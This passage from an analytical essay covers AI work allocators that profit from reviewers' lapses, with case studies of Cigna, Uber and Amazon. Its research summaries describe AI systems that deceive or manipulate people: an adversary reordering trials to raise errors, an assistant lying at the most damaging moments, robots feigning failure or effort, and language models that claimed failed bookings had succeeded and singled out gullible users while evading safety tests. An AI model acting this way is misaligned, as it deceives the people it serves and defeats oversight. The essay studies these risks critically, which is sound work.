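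This error can lead to others. The insurer may decide that a system with 99 per cent accuracy needs less review and give her more claims per hour. If the insurer trains the next version on her decisions, 4 of the 5 errors become examples of correct answers. An allocator that learns from these records when to hand claims to people will also overestimate the system's accuracy and send them too few.

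*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much this can inflate a model's apparent accuracy. In its experiment, 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as whether a speaker distrusted vaccines. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by the AI model GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. The paper graded GPT-4's labels against each group's answers using an F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary labels and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided group's answers and 0.79 against those of the group that had seen its suggestions.

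Some of that gain may be legitimate, because the themes were open to interpretation and the suggestions may have helped people notice labels they would have missed. Fatigue doesn't explain the gain, since people who saw suggestions did not work faster or fail the comprehension checks more often than those who didn't. So approvals can inflate a model's measured accuracy even when reviewers are paying attention.

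Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated what happens when developers keep retraining on such records. They used data from 31,269 intensive-care stays to train models that predict which patients will die. If a doctor believes a wrong prediction of death and replaces treatment with palliative care, the patient may die, and the record will then seem to confirm the prediction. As Adam and colleagues retrained one model on such records, its false alarms kept increasing. Someone watching only a standard measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk would have missed this, because that measure stayed about the same.

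False alarms generally rose more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. The simulation assumed that every false alarm a doctor believed ended in death, so it shows how the loop works but not how large the effect would be in a hospital. The insurer's loop is more direct because the approval itself becomes a training label.

According to *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024), the general condition for a feedback loop is that people use a system's predictions often and follow them closely. People do not always do the latter. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found that experts still dealt with a model's errors, although they took less initiative. Reviewers slow the loop when they correct most errors, but they correct fewer when they are tired or overly trusting.

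### When the argument fails

A well-chosen objective would remove this problem if the operator found enough errors and penalized them in proportion to the harm they cause. Zhang and colleagues could do this in their simulations because they knew the right answer for every image. Operators also find some real errors quickly, as when a parcel sent to the wrong address comes back. They usually don't find an overpaid insurance claim quickly, because the claimant has no reason to complain.

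Carroll and colleagues are more pessimistic. They compared eight possible objectives for systems that can change what people want, and found that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. Someone whose preferences have changed may sincerely approve of the change, so it is unclear whose judgement should count. That problem is smaller in a review queue, because the reviewer's tiredness doesn't affect whether a bill is forged. The insurer mainly has to pay to find out which decisions were wrong (see "Writing safeguards into the allocation objective"). The question of whose judgement should count returns if the score depends on the reviewer's own opinion, such as how satisfied she is with the AI system.

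A second objection is that most allocators are too simple to learn that human lapses increase their reward. Krueger and colleagues provide some support for this with a simulated news recommender, in which the outer loop increased the change in users only among programs that were more than 60 per cent accurate. But in another of their tests, Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods, learned the unwanted behaviour in three of five runs. It did so without an outer loop, even though they had set it to consider only the immediate reward.

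The amount of data matters too. In the invented example, the rested reviewer rejects 4 per cent of decisions and the tired one rejects 1 per cent. An insurer would need about 420 decisions under each schedule, or three days' work for one reviewer, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the reviewer's catch rate dropped only from 75 to 65 per cent, the insurer would need about 21,000 decisions under each schedule, which would take one reviewer about 140 working days but a company with 200 reviewers less than a day.

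The objection therefore holds for small teams whose catch rates vary little, for rules that nobody tunes, and for allocators that cannot change the order, pace or mix of work. It is weaker for large operations that continually adjust their settings. "Experiments in which optimisers learned to use human weaknesses" describes systems that found such policies.

Another objection is that lapses usually hurt the operator, who will want to prevent them. If the insurer bears all the harm in the example, switching to the tired reviewer raises the allocator's score by 12 points per 100 decisions but leaves the company 48 points worse off. A company that noticed this would stop the switching. Scoring the allocator over a longer period may help the company notice. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gains a click today but later reduces users' trust in the recommendations. A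 system that counts only the next click will favour clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. An insurer could score its allocator over a year and include fraud losses and the cost of replacing reviewers who resign.

A longer period won't help if the losses come out of another department's budget and never enter the allocator's score. Even then, the company has a reason to investigate when its total losses rise. It has no financial reason to investigate when a tired reviewer approves wrong refusals and the claimants don't appeal, because those errors save the company money.

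## Experiments in which optimisers learned to use human weaknesses

The example of the invented insurer shows that an objective can reward lapses, but not that an optimiser would discover how to cause them. In some experiments, researchers deliberately trained a system to make people err, which shows what is possible. In others, they gave a system an ordinary goal, such as clearing a table or pleasing a user, and misleading people turned out to help the system achieve it. The evidence from real people is stronger for the deliberate attacks. The experiments with ordinary goals are closer to the position of an insurer that means no harm, although no system in either group allocated real work.

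### Rearranging a response-inhibition task

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, published a general method for steering people's choices. It has three steps:

1. People do a task in the ordinary way, and the researchers train a small neural network with memory to predict each response from what has happened so far.
2. The researchers freeze this network and use it as a simulated person. They train a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary controls part of the task and earns a reward when the simulated person does what the researchers want.
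3. The adversary runs the task for new, real people.

The simulated person is necessary because reinforcement learning needs far more practice than volunteers could provide.

The test closest to a review queue was a "go/no-go" task, which measures how well people hold back a habitual response. People saw a shape on each of 350 trials. They had to press the space bar on 90 per cent of trials and do nothing on the other 10 per cent, when a "no-go" shape appeared. Pressing becomes a habit, much as approving does for a reviewer whose AI system is nearly always right. The adversary could decide only when the no-go shapes appeared, not how many there were, and it had no information about how a particular person was responding.

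The 770 people who saw the shapes in random order made 9.5 errors on average. The 139 people who saw them in the adversary's order made 11.7, or 23 per cent more. The adversary had put more of the no-go shapes towards the end, where people in the original data were more likely to press by mistake. It didn't put them all there, probably because people would then have had to stay alert for only a short time. The adversary learned to exploit a fatigue-like pattern in the simulated person's responses just by rearranging the trials, although nobody had programmed in a theory of fatigue.

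Dezfouli and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two orders. The 770 people took part earlier and supplied the data for the simulated person, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The analysis also left out anyone with 32 or more errors, about a quarter of the original volunteers. If the adversary pushed some people over that limit, their results were excluded and the true effect was larger than reported.

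In another task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and the adversary decided in advance which choices would earn a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. The 157 participants still chose the adversary's target square 70 per cent of the time. The adversary assigned rewards to the other square mostly when people were unlikely to choose it, so they seldom saw those rewards.

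The last task was a ten-round investment game. A person could send money to the adversary, the experimenters tripled it, and the adversary decided how much to send back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to make the two sides' earnings equal, produced a smaller gap than random repayments did. Both were trained against the same model of human behaviour and differed only in their objectives, as did the two insurers with identical records of a reviewer's afternoon catch rate.

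More recently, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to teams. Seventy-five students, in teams of three, answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. After hearing the assistant's answer, each student divided points among the team's answers according to whom they trusted. For ten rounds the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. For the next 15, it used a model of the students' trust to decide when a wrong answer would do the most damage. When it lied, it backed the answer of the best player so far, provided that player was wrong. The attacks harmed the teams, but students gave the assistant less influence as its mistakes accumulated, so an attacker of this kind has to limit how often it lies.

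### An audit for steering

Counting rewards or no-go trials won't reveal an adversary that leaves those numbers unchanged. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues instead look for traces of the adversary in the person's behaviour, using the same two kinds of task, the choice between two options and the go/no-go task.

The method fits a very small network, with four memory units, to a person's choices. The auditor then calculates where the network would settle if the same event, such as choosing one option and getting nothing, repeated indefinitely. This point, called a fixed point or attractor, indicates which way the person leans. In the two-option task, steering moved it from −0.24 to +1.11, reversing the lean. The proposed audit calculates the point for each user and flags anyone whose point has moved outside the range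 found in people who are not being steered.

An insurer could not use this audit as it stands. It would need records from reviewers whom no allocator had influenced, and an equivalent of an unrewarded choice in a queue of claims. A reviewer's behaviour might also change because she was ill or the claims had changed, so the auditor would need to know how often the method raises a false alarm.

George and colleagues report that a person's resting point before any steering predicts her susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60. They suggest using this correlation to identify people at risk, but an operator could also use it to choose whom to steer.

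### Failing on purpose to lower trust

In trust-aware planning, a robot keeps an estimate of how much a person trusts it and takes into account how its own actions will change that trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for something, the person could let it continue or take over. Both shared one score:

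| Outcome | Each bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used data from 222 people online to model how trust changed and how it affected people's decisions to take over from the robot. Trust rose after a success and fell after a failure, and it fell further when it had been high. From this model they calculated the robot's best plan, which was to start with the bottles and leave the glass until last. They compared this plan with that of a robot that ignored trust and reached for the glass first.

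Among 201 people who worked with videos of the robot, those in the trust-aware group took the glass away from it 31 per cent less often. Among 20 people who worked with a real arm, the figure was 71 per cent. The robot never failed in these tests, so every takeover was unnecessary and the new order improved the score. But the same order might also have discouraged people from stopping a robot that often broke glasses. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so the evidence that behaviour changed is stronger than the evidence that trust caused the change.

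Chen and colleagues then calculated what the robot should do if it had a 90 per cent chance of dropping the glass. They allowed it to fail deliberately at any object and lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The best plan was to test the person with the can first. If she let the robot take it, the robot inferred that she trusted it too much, and it deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass. By then she was likely to take over the glass. If she took over the can, the robot had no need to fail on purpose.

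Failing with all three bottles can raise the overall expected score. If the person lets the robot try the glass, the expected score for the glass is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if she takes over. Failing with the bottles lowers the score by at most 0.9, so it is worthwhile if it makes her more likely to take over by at least 0.9 / 7.8, or about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the required increase would have been 38 percentage points.

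In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. No real person saw the robot fail on purpose, so the result shows only that the plan scores better under the learned model.

The plan passes the replacement test. A person who trusted the robot exactly as much as it deserved would take the glass without the robot having to drop any bottles, and the score would rise. The robot therefore accommodates her excessive trust, but does so by pretending to be clumsier than it is. Chen and colleagues note that their robot arm couldn't speak. An AI system that can display a sentence could more honestly warn the reviewer that it is often wrong about claims like this one.

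### Gaining from the assumption that a robot is straightforward

The table-clearing robot and the person had the same goal. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) examines what happens when their goals differ and the person doesn't know the robot's goal. People tend to interpret a robot's actions as the best way of pursuing its goal and don't expect it to try to influence them. A robot that can predict this can take advantage of it.

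In the example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates in a round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. At the end, each scores one point for every plate on the table, minus a penalty for their own effort. For each round, the penalty is the square of the number of plates they carried, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

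If the person knows the robot's cost, the robot brings two plates in each round:

- robot: 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4
- person: 4

Now suppose she doesn't know it, and the robot brings only one plate. Let θ be its unknown cost. Bringing two plates is better for a straightforward robot when 2 − 4θ > 1 − θ, which means when θ is below one third. She concludes that θ must be higher and that the robot finds carrying hard, so she brings two plates in the second round while it does nothing:

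- robot: 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8
- person: 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2

The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table has one plate fewer. The robot never makes a false statement, but it does less than it could, and she draws the wrong conclusion from that.

A more suspicious person, who knows that the robot may be acting for effect, is still persuaded by the single plate if she has no idea how hard carrying is for the robot. If she has good reason to believe that carrying is easy for it, the trick fails and the robot brings all four plates. Knowing what the allocator is scored on would give a reviewer the equivalent protection.

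The same kind of planning can help both sides. In one simulation, a robot and a simulated person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, which signalled that its objective gave heavy weight to saving its own effort, so the person took over more of the work. Both did better than under the two alternative strategies because they stopped working from different assumptions. Losey and Sadigh call such actions communicative. When the person did not learn from the robot's actions, however, the pulling could waste effort and leave the robot worse off.

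The researchers also tested ten people, who used a keyboard to balance a pole on a cart with a virtual robot's help. Under one strategy, the robot began by pushing the pole off balance to get the person more involved, which might be useful in physical rehabilitation, where robots tend to help too much. The researchers wrote this strategy by hand, based on their model. Participants did more of the work, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. Participants also wrongly concluded that keeping the pole upright was not the robot's goal, yet they did not rate their understanding of the robot significantly lower. A reviewer's claim to understand her AI system is therefore weak evidence that she does.

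### Advice to a person who does the opposite

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, show how much a robot's honesty can depend on its model of the person. In their simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. The gear takes time to put on, but without it a threat will injure her. Using the paper's weights for injury and time, each site costs:

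| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Trust, t, is the chance that she follows the robot's recommendation. The simulation compares two assumptions about what she does otherwise. Either she does the opposite, or she ignores the recommendation and uses her own judgement.

Suppose the robot is almost certain that there is a threat, so she should wear the gear. If she does the opposite of advice she distrusts, honest advice gets her into the gear with probability t, and false advice with probability 1 − t. Honesty changes her chance of wearing it by:

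t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1

This is negative whenever t is below one half, so false advice works better. If she falls back on her own judgement, let o be the chance that she would choose the gear unaided. Honesty then changes her chance of wearing it by:

[t + (1 − t)·o] − (1 − t)·o = t

This is never negative, so the robot gains nothing by misleading her.

With t at one third and a person who does the opposite, honest advice leads to an expected cost of 93.7 and false advice to 77.3. False advice also makes the next deception more reliable. In the simulation, trust is the share of her experiences that are good, and she starts with 50 good and 100 bad. Each correct recommendation adds 10 good experiences, and each wrong one adds 20 bad. When she enters the site and finds the threat, the false advice counts as wrong, and her trust falls from 0.33 to 0.29. She will now do the opposite 71 per cent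 of the time. The robot benefits from lowering trust that is already low, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as one who reliably obeys.

To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking reward, a bonus for every recommendation that raises trust. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site and shrinks to almost nothing by the last. In the example, it outweighs the 16 points that false advice would save. The table gives average results over 10,000 runs in which trust starts at 0.33 and the robot's information is no more accurate than the person's.

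| Robot's assumption about a distrustful person | What she really does | Trust-seeking reward | Final trust | Mission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | No | 0.24 | −791 |
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | Yes | 0.35 | −842 |
| Does the opposite | Uses her own judgement | No | 0.24 | −803 |
| Uses her own judgement | Uses her own judgement | No | 0.45 | −727 |

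The bonus kept trust from falling but made the mission score about 6 per cent worse, so a builder who looked only at the score would remove the bonus. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus lowered the score by only about two points, so it hurt the score mainly when the person already distrusted the robot.

The last two rows show the effect of a wrong model. If the person uses her own judgement, a robot that expects her to do the opposite of what it recommends scores 76 points worse than one that assumes correctly. It also destroys trust that would otherwise have grown. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on each other, but they didn't test whether people respond to robots in this way. The study's age matters little, because the robot's plan is the calculated optimum for its model. A more capable planner with the same assumptions would reach the same policy.

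A follow-up by Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, lets the builder limit how much the bonus may reduce the mission score. In simulation, the robot was honest in more situations when the limit was higher. But when the limit was very high, the robot's total reward was higher if it started with a distrustful person, apparently because it could still earn more of the bonus. "Writing safeguards into the allocation objective" covers other ways to change an objective.

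### Language models that singled out susceptible users

The robots in these studies planned with an explicit model of trust. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a language model can learn whom to mislead even without an explicit model of trust. They repeatedly let a model talk to users simulated by a second language model, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained the first model on those ratings.

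In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that always returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the failure. After training, the model often said the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling.

In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few, labelled "gameable", rewarded encouragement to continue. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from their background descriptions, which usually implied that they were gullible. The result was the same when the descriptions didn't imply this, so any detail that reliably distinguishes susceptible users may be enough for a model to target them.

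Two common remedies gave limited protection. Adding standard safety data to the training mix had little effect, even at 75 per cent of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying and instead steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent gameable users. Tests that average results across ordinary users will probably miss behaviour that targets only a few people.

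No real users took part, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and use such a weakness, but it doesn't measure how many people have it. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, with human participants, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers. They also note that, unlike with users, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that rater's weaknesses. An allocator that keeps a separate record for each reviewer does have such information about the people it assigns work to.

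### How far the results apply to allocating work

Dezfouli called his research "theoretical" in a CSIRO (2021) announcement. All these experiments used games, simulations or short tasks, but each has a counterpart in a review queue.

| Study | Real people in the main result | What raised the system's score | Similar choice for an allocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, go/no-go task | 139, plus 770 for comparison | Human errors | When doubtful claims arrive |
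| Chen and colleagues, order of objects | 221 | The team's score | Whether easy claims come before doubtful ones |
| Chen and colleagues, deliberate failure | None | The team's score | Whether to plant visible mistakes |
| Losey and Sadigh, plates | None | The robot's own score | How much work to leave to the reviewer |
| Guo and colleagues, threat search | None | The mission score | What to tell a reviewer who distrusts the system |
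| Williams and colleagues, user feedback | None | Simulated users' approval | Which reviewer gets which claims |

The go/no-go result is the most relevant, because the adversary controlled only the order and had no data on individuals. If the whole effect carried over, a reviewer who misses 5 wrong proposals out of 20 would miss about 6. The effect may be smaller, because people must respond almost at once in the go/no-go task, whereas a claim stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. The mammogram readers in the CO-OPS trial also detected cancers at a steady rate, so an adversary trained on their records would have achieved little by moving the cancers to the end of a batch. The risk is probably greater where the allocator also sets the pace.

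Unlike the insurer, the adversary also had the advantage of immediate feedback on whether each response was an error. An allocator scored on approvals does not need this feedback, because it can learn from the ordinary log when a doubtful claim is most likely to be approved.

An allocator trained in simulation may be less effective with real people. In the task with two squares, the adversary got simulated people to choose the target 76 per cent of the time and real people 70 per cent. Guo's robot did much worse when its model of the person was wrong. But an allocator with a poor model of its reviewers can still harm them by wearing them out or destroying their trust, even if it gains nothing.

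Chen's experiment is better evidence about trust, because real people intervened less after watching the robot succeed with easy objects. An allocator could produce a similar effect by sending a reviewer a run of easy claims before a doubtful one. But the robot's task had only five objects, whereas a reviewer handles 150 claims a day for months. Over that time, she may become more trusting or notice the pattern.

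Targeting individuals may be the easiest result to reproduce at work. Suppose a company has 200 reviewers, of whom 196 stop 75 per cent of wrong proposals and four stop only 20 per cent. The average catch rate across reviewers is still 74 per cent, but if the allocator sends those four a fifth of all the wrong proposals, the company stops only 64 per cent. A rule that sends each doubtful claim to whoever closes such claims fastest could produce this pattern without any machine learning.

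## Judging allocations already in use

The researchers in those experiments wrote the scoring rules themselves. A regulator, journalist or union official looking at a working system rarely sees the scoring rule, and can't run the replacement test because nobody will let them swap the staff. They can still learn a lot by asking five questions:

1. **What is the person assigned?** This includes what she can see when she decides, because a reviewer without the file can't check it.
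2. **How much time does she have?** Hours worked divided by cases closed gives a rough answer.
3. **What does the operator count as success?** Scorecards and internal presentations are better evidence than public statements.
4. **Who pays for a miss?** It may be the operator, the worker, a customer or a passer-by.
5. **Did the operator know of the limit?** Complaints, earlier accidents and internal studies can show this. An operator that has measured the limit, as Anthropic did for Claude Code's permission prompts, can't later call it a surprise.

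The first two answers show whether a careful person could do the job, and the next two show whether the operator gains when that person fails. If the operator would do worse if people stopped lapsing, it relies on the lapse. If it gains nothing from the lapse but knew of the problem and left it alone, it tolerates the lapse. If there is no good evidence that it gained or knew, the lapse was merely foreseeable, meaning that anyone who checked existing research would have expected it.

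It also matters whether an allocation came from a manager, a fixed rule or a learned allocator, because the remedies differ. A company can overrule a manager or rewrite a fixed rule, but a learned allocator may return to the same behaviour after a correction if its objective stays the same. In the four cases below, the important choices came from managers and fixed rules, and there is no evidence that an AI system learned to exploit anyone's lapses. Much of the evidence comes from leaks, lawsuits and investigations, which are more likely to cover things that went wrong, and the operators dispute a good deal of it.

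### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, checks some bills with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the test or treatment on the bill with the patient's diagnosis code. Cigna pays automatically if the pair is on its list, and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to decide whether care was medically necessary.

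In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal records, reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

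Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and is applied after treatment, and that it therefore denies payment rather than care. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, in Becker's, adds that, according to the company, doctors receive no more than 50 claims at a time for individual review. The two sides answer the five questions very differently.

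| Question | ProPublica's reporting | Cigna's account |
|---|---|---|
| What are doctors assigned? | Batches of denials to sign without opening patient files | Claims whose codes don't match, for a doctor to review |
| How much time do they have? | 1.2 seconds a claim on average | Enough for a review, because the cases are simple |
| What counts as success? | Monthly scorecards show how fast each doctor clears cases | Faster payment, with no incentive for doctors to deny claims |
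| Who pays for a wrong denial? | Patients, many of whom pay instead of appealing | Usually not the patient, because in-network providers shouldn't bill for it |
| Did Cigna know? | Some executives thought the system might be in a legal grey zone | The process is routine, and 94 per cent of the claims it covers are paid automatically |

Cigna's lawyers later called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). They said that doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They did not offer a different figure.

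The system's economics are more informative than the argument about seconds. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim through ordinary review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, which was more than paying for a cheap test. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and estimated in an internal presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. If ordinary review costs more than $135, reviewing each claim that way would wipe out the saving. On these figures, the system saved money only because doctors did very little checking.

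If ProPublica's sources are right, the failure to check was part of the design rather than a tired reviewer's lapse. Even an alert doctor has no way of noticing that a denial is wrong without the patient's file. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that requiring manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more medical directors.

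Cigna's best defence is that the checks would have found few errors. If the list is accurate, a claim that doesn't match it should be denied however long the doctor looks at it. There is no public figure for how many denials were wrong, so this defence can't be tested. A case followed by ProPublica shows only that the system can be wrong. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for a patient who was himself a doctor. He appealed and lost, then went to an outside reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary.

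Appeals don't provide the missing number either. In a letter to Cigna, which ProPublica reported in May 2023, the chair of a House committee noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment, and that about 80 per cent of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those figures come from a different process from PxDx, and people probably appeal the refusals they have the best chance of reversing. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal PxDx denials. If people appealed wrong denials at the same rate as right ones, appeals would reveal about one wrong denial in 20, well below the one in five at which the invented insurer's allocator would stop gaining from lapses. The real share may be higher, because patients with a good case have more reason to appeal and doctors can resubmit a bill with a corrected code.

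Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) threw out their claim for unpaid benefits but let others proceed. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated PxDx. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors allegedly spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even provide oversight. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so neither statement is a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six patients could no longer challenge PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence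 that it had not been used on their claims and they had none to the contrary.

Cigna (2025) formally denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. The five questions apply whatever the process is called. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients' lawyers proposed to apply by 29 October 2026 to represent everyone affected, and the court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

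According to ProPublica, Cigna relied on its doctors not checking. Managers made that choice more than a decade ago and wrote it into a fixed list. The documents in the lawsuit may show how often Cigna reversed PxDx denials, which would be the best available evidence on whether the missing checks mattered.

### Uber's next trip

A ride-hailing app controls the pace of a driver's work. Noam Scheiber's *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons* (The New York Times, April 2017) described several ways Uber kept drivers on the road. Forward dispatch offered a driver her next trip before the current one had ended, which Scheiber compared to Netflix starting the next episode automatically. A driver who tried to log off might see a message that she was $10 short of earning $330, with a prompt to confirm that she wanted to stop.

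Forward dispatch has an obvious innocent purpose, which is to reduce waiting. Suppose a driver makes 20 trips a day and the feature cuts her average wait from six minutes to two. She spends 80 fewer minutes a day waiting without pay, passengers get a car sooner, and Uber benefits even if she never tires. The feature would therefore probably pass the replacement test. But those 80 minutes were also her chance to rest, and losing them was a foreseeable effect of the feature. Maya Choksi, a senior Uber official, told Scheiber that drivers had complained they could never go offline, and that Uber redesigned the feature in response. It added a pause button.

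The log-off prompts are harder to defend. The $330 target came from the app rather than the driver, and any extra hours the prompts produced came from drivers who worked longer than they had planned. Some of them may have been glad of the reminder. But a driver who was too tired to go on safely would be making a mistake by staying on the road, and Uber would earn its share of the fares while she, her passengers and other road users bore most of the risk. Scheiber's article doesn't establish how often this happened or whether it caused any crashes. The prompts relied on a known weakness in how people make decisions, and dangerous fatigue was a foreseeable result.

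Uber replied that drivers can stop work at the tap of a button and that the decision to drive is entirely theirs. This is true, but it leaves the decision with someone whose judgement may be fading, which is the usual argument for limiting drivers' hours. In February 2018, Uber began forcing US drivers offline for six hours after 12 hours of driving. A hard limit works whatever prompts the app shows, though the app can't count hours a driver has already worked for a competitor.

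Uber's staff designed the prompts and the dispatch feature. Scheiber reported that the company used behavioural science and experiments, but did not report that its matching software had learned when drivers were tired.

More recent research suggests that some drivers face long waits between trips rather than an unbroken chain of them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which sets fares and pay trip by trip, pay fell and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. Lower pay can also lengthen the day. A driver who needs £160 has to work eight hours at £20 an hour but ten at £16. The study examined pay and job allocation, so it is not evidence about fatigue. The researchers also worked with drivers and union organisers, so the drivers who shared their data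 may not be typical.

### Amazon's studies of pace and injury

In the Amazon case, the dispute is mostly about the fifth question, because the company itself had studied the limit. In *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported after an 18-month investigation that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. In each of the seven years before the report, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses.

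Committee staff described two internal studies. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024), Amazon began them after injuries surged in 2019. One of them, Project Soteria, started in 2020 and examined two temporary pandemic policies: giving workers more time off and suspending discipline for those who failed to meet speed requirements. ABC News reported in *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* that the study found both policies lowered the risk of injury and recommended making them permanent. Amazon's leaders refused, saying this might "negatively impact" productivity.

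In 2021, Project Elderwand estimated that workers who take items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. That is about one movement every 19 seconds. Workers told the Senate committee that they regularly exceeded this limit. Committee staff found that Amazon never enforced it, because of the possible effect on "customer experience", and instead kept using very short breaks that had not reduced such injuries.

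The committee also found that Amazon's leaders changed Soteria's goal from reducing injuries to maximising productivity without increasing injuries. The new goal sounds balanced, but the two lead to different places:

- original goal: minimise injuries
- new goal: maximise output, subject to injuries ≤ current level

Under the new goal, a change that cut injuries by a third and output by 1 per cent would count as a failure. Any safety improvement would also create room to speed up the work until injuries returned to their old level. An allocator built to this goal would use the current number of injuries as an allowance, much as scheduling software can use the limit on fatigue scores in the US passenger-rail rules.

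Amazon called the main premise of the report "fundamentally flawed" and accused the committee of twisting information to support a false narrative. It also says a later internal review found Soteria's analysis unsound. Committee staff say a separate team did that review and blamed injuries on workers' "frailty". Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the data. The pandemic changed a lot in warehouses besides time off and discipline, so separating the effects would have been difficult. The committee's evidence is also limited. The nearly 500 workers who chose to share their experiences may have had worse ones than their colleagues. Amazon supplied only 285 documents, and almost half were training materials for first-aid staff.

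If the committee is right, Amazon tolerated a known limit but did not rely on anyone exceeding it. A worker who never hurt her back would pick at least as many items, so Amazon's output would not fall if she replaced one who got hurt. Amazon gained from the pace, which also caused the injuries, and workers bore much of the harm. Managers chose to tolerate this. Software tracked how fast people worked, but the committee's findings don't show that a system learned to push them past the limit.

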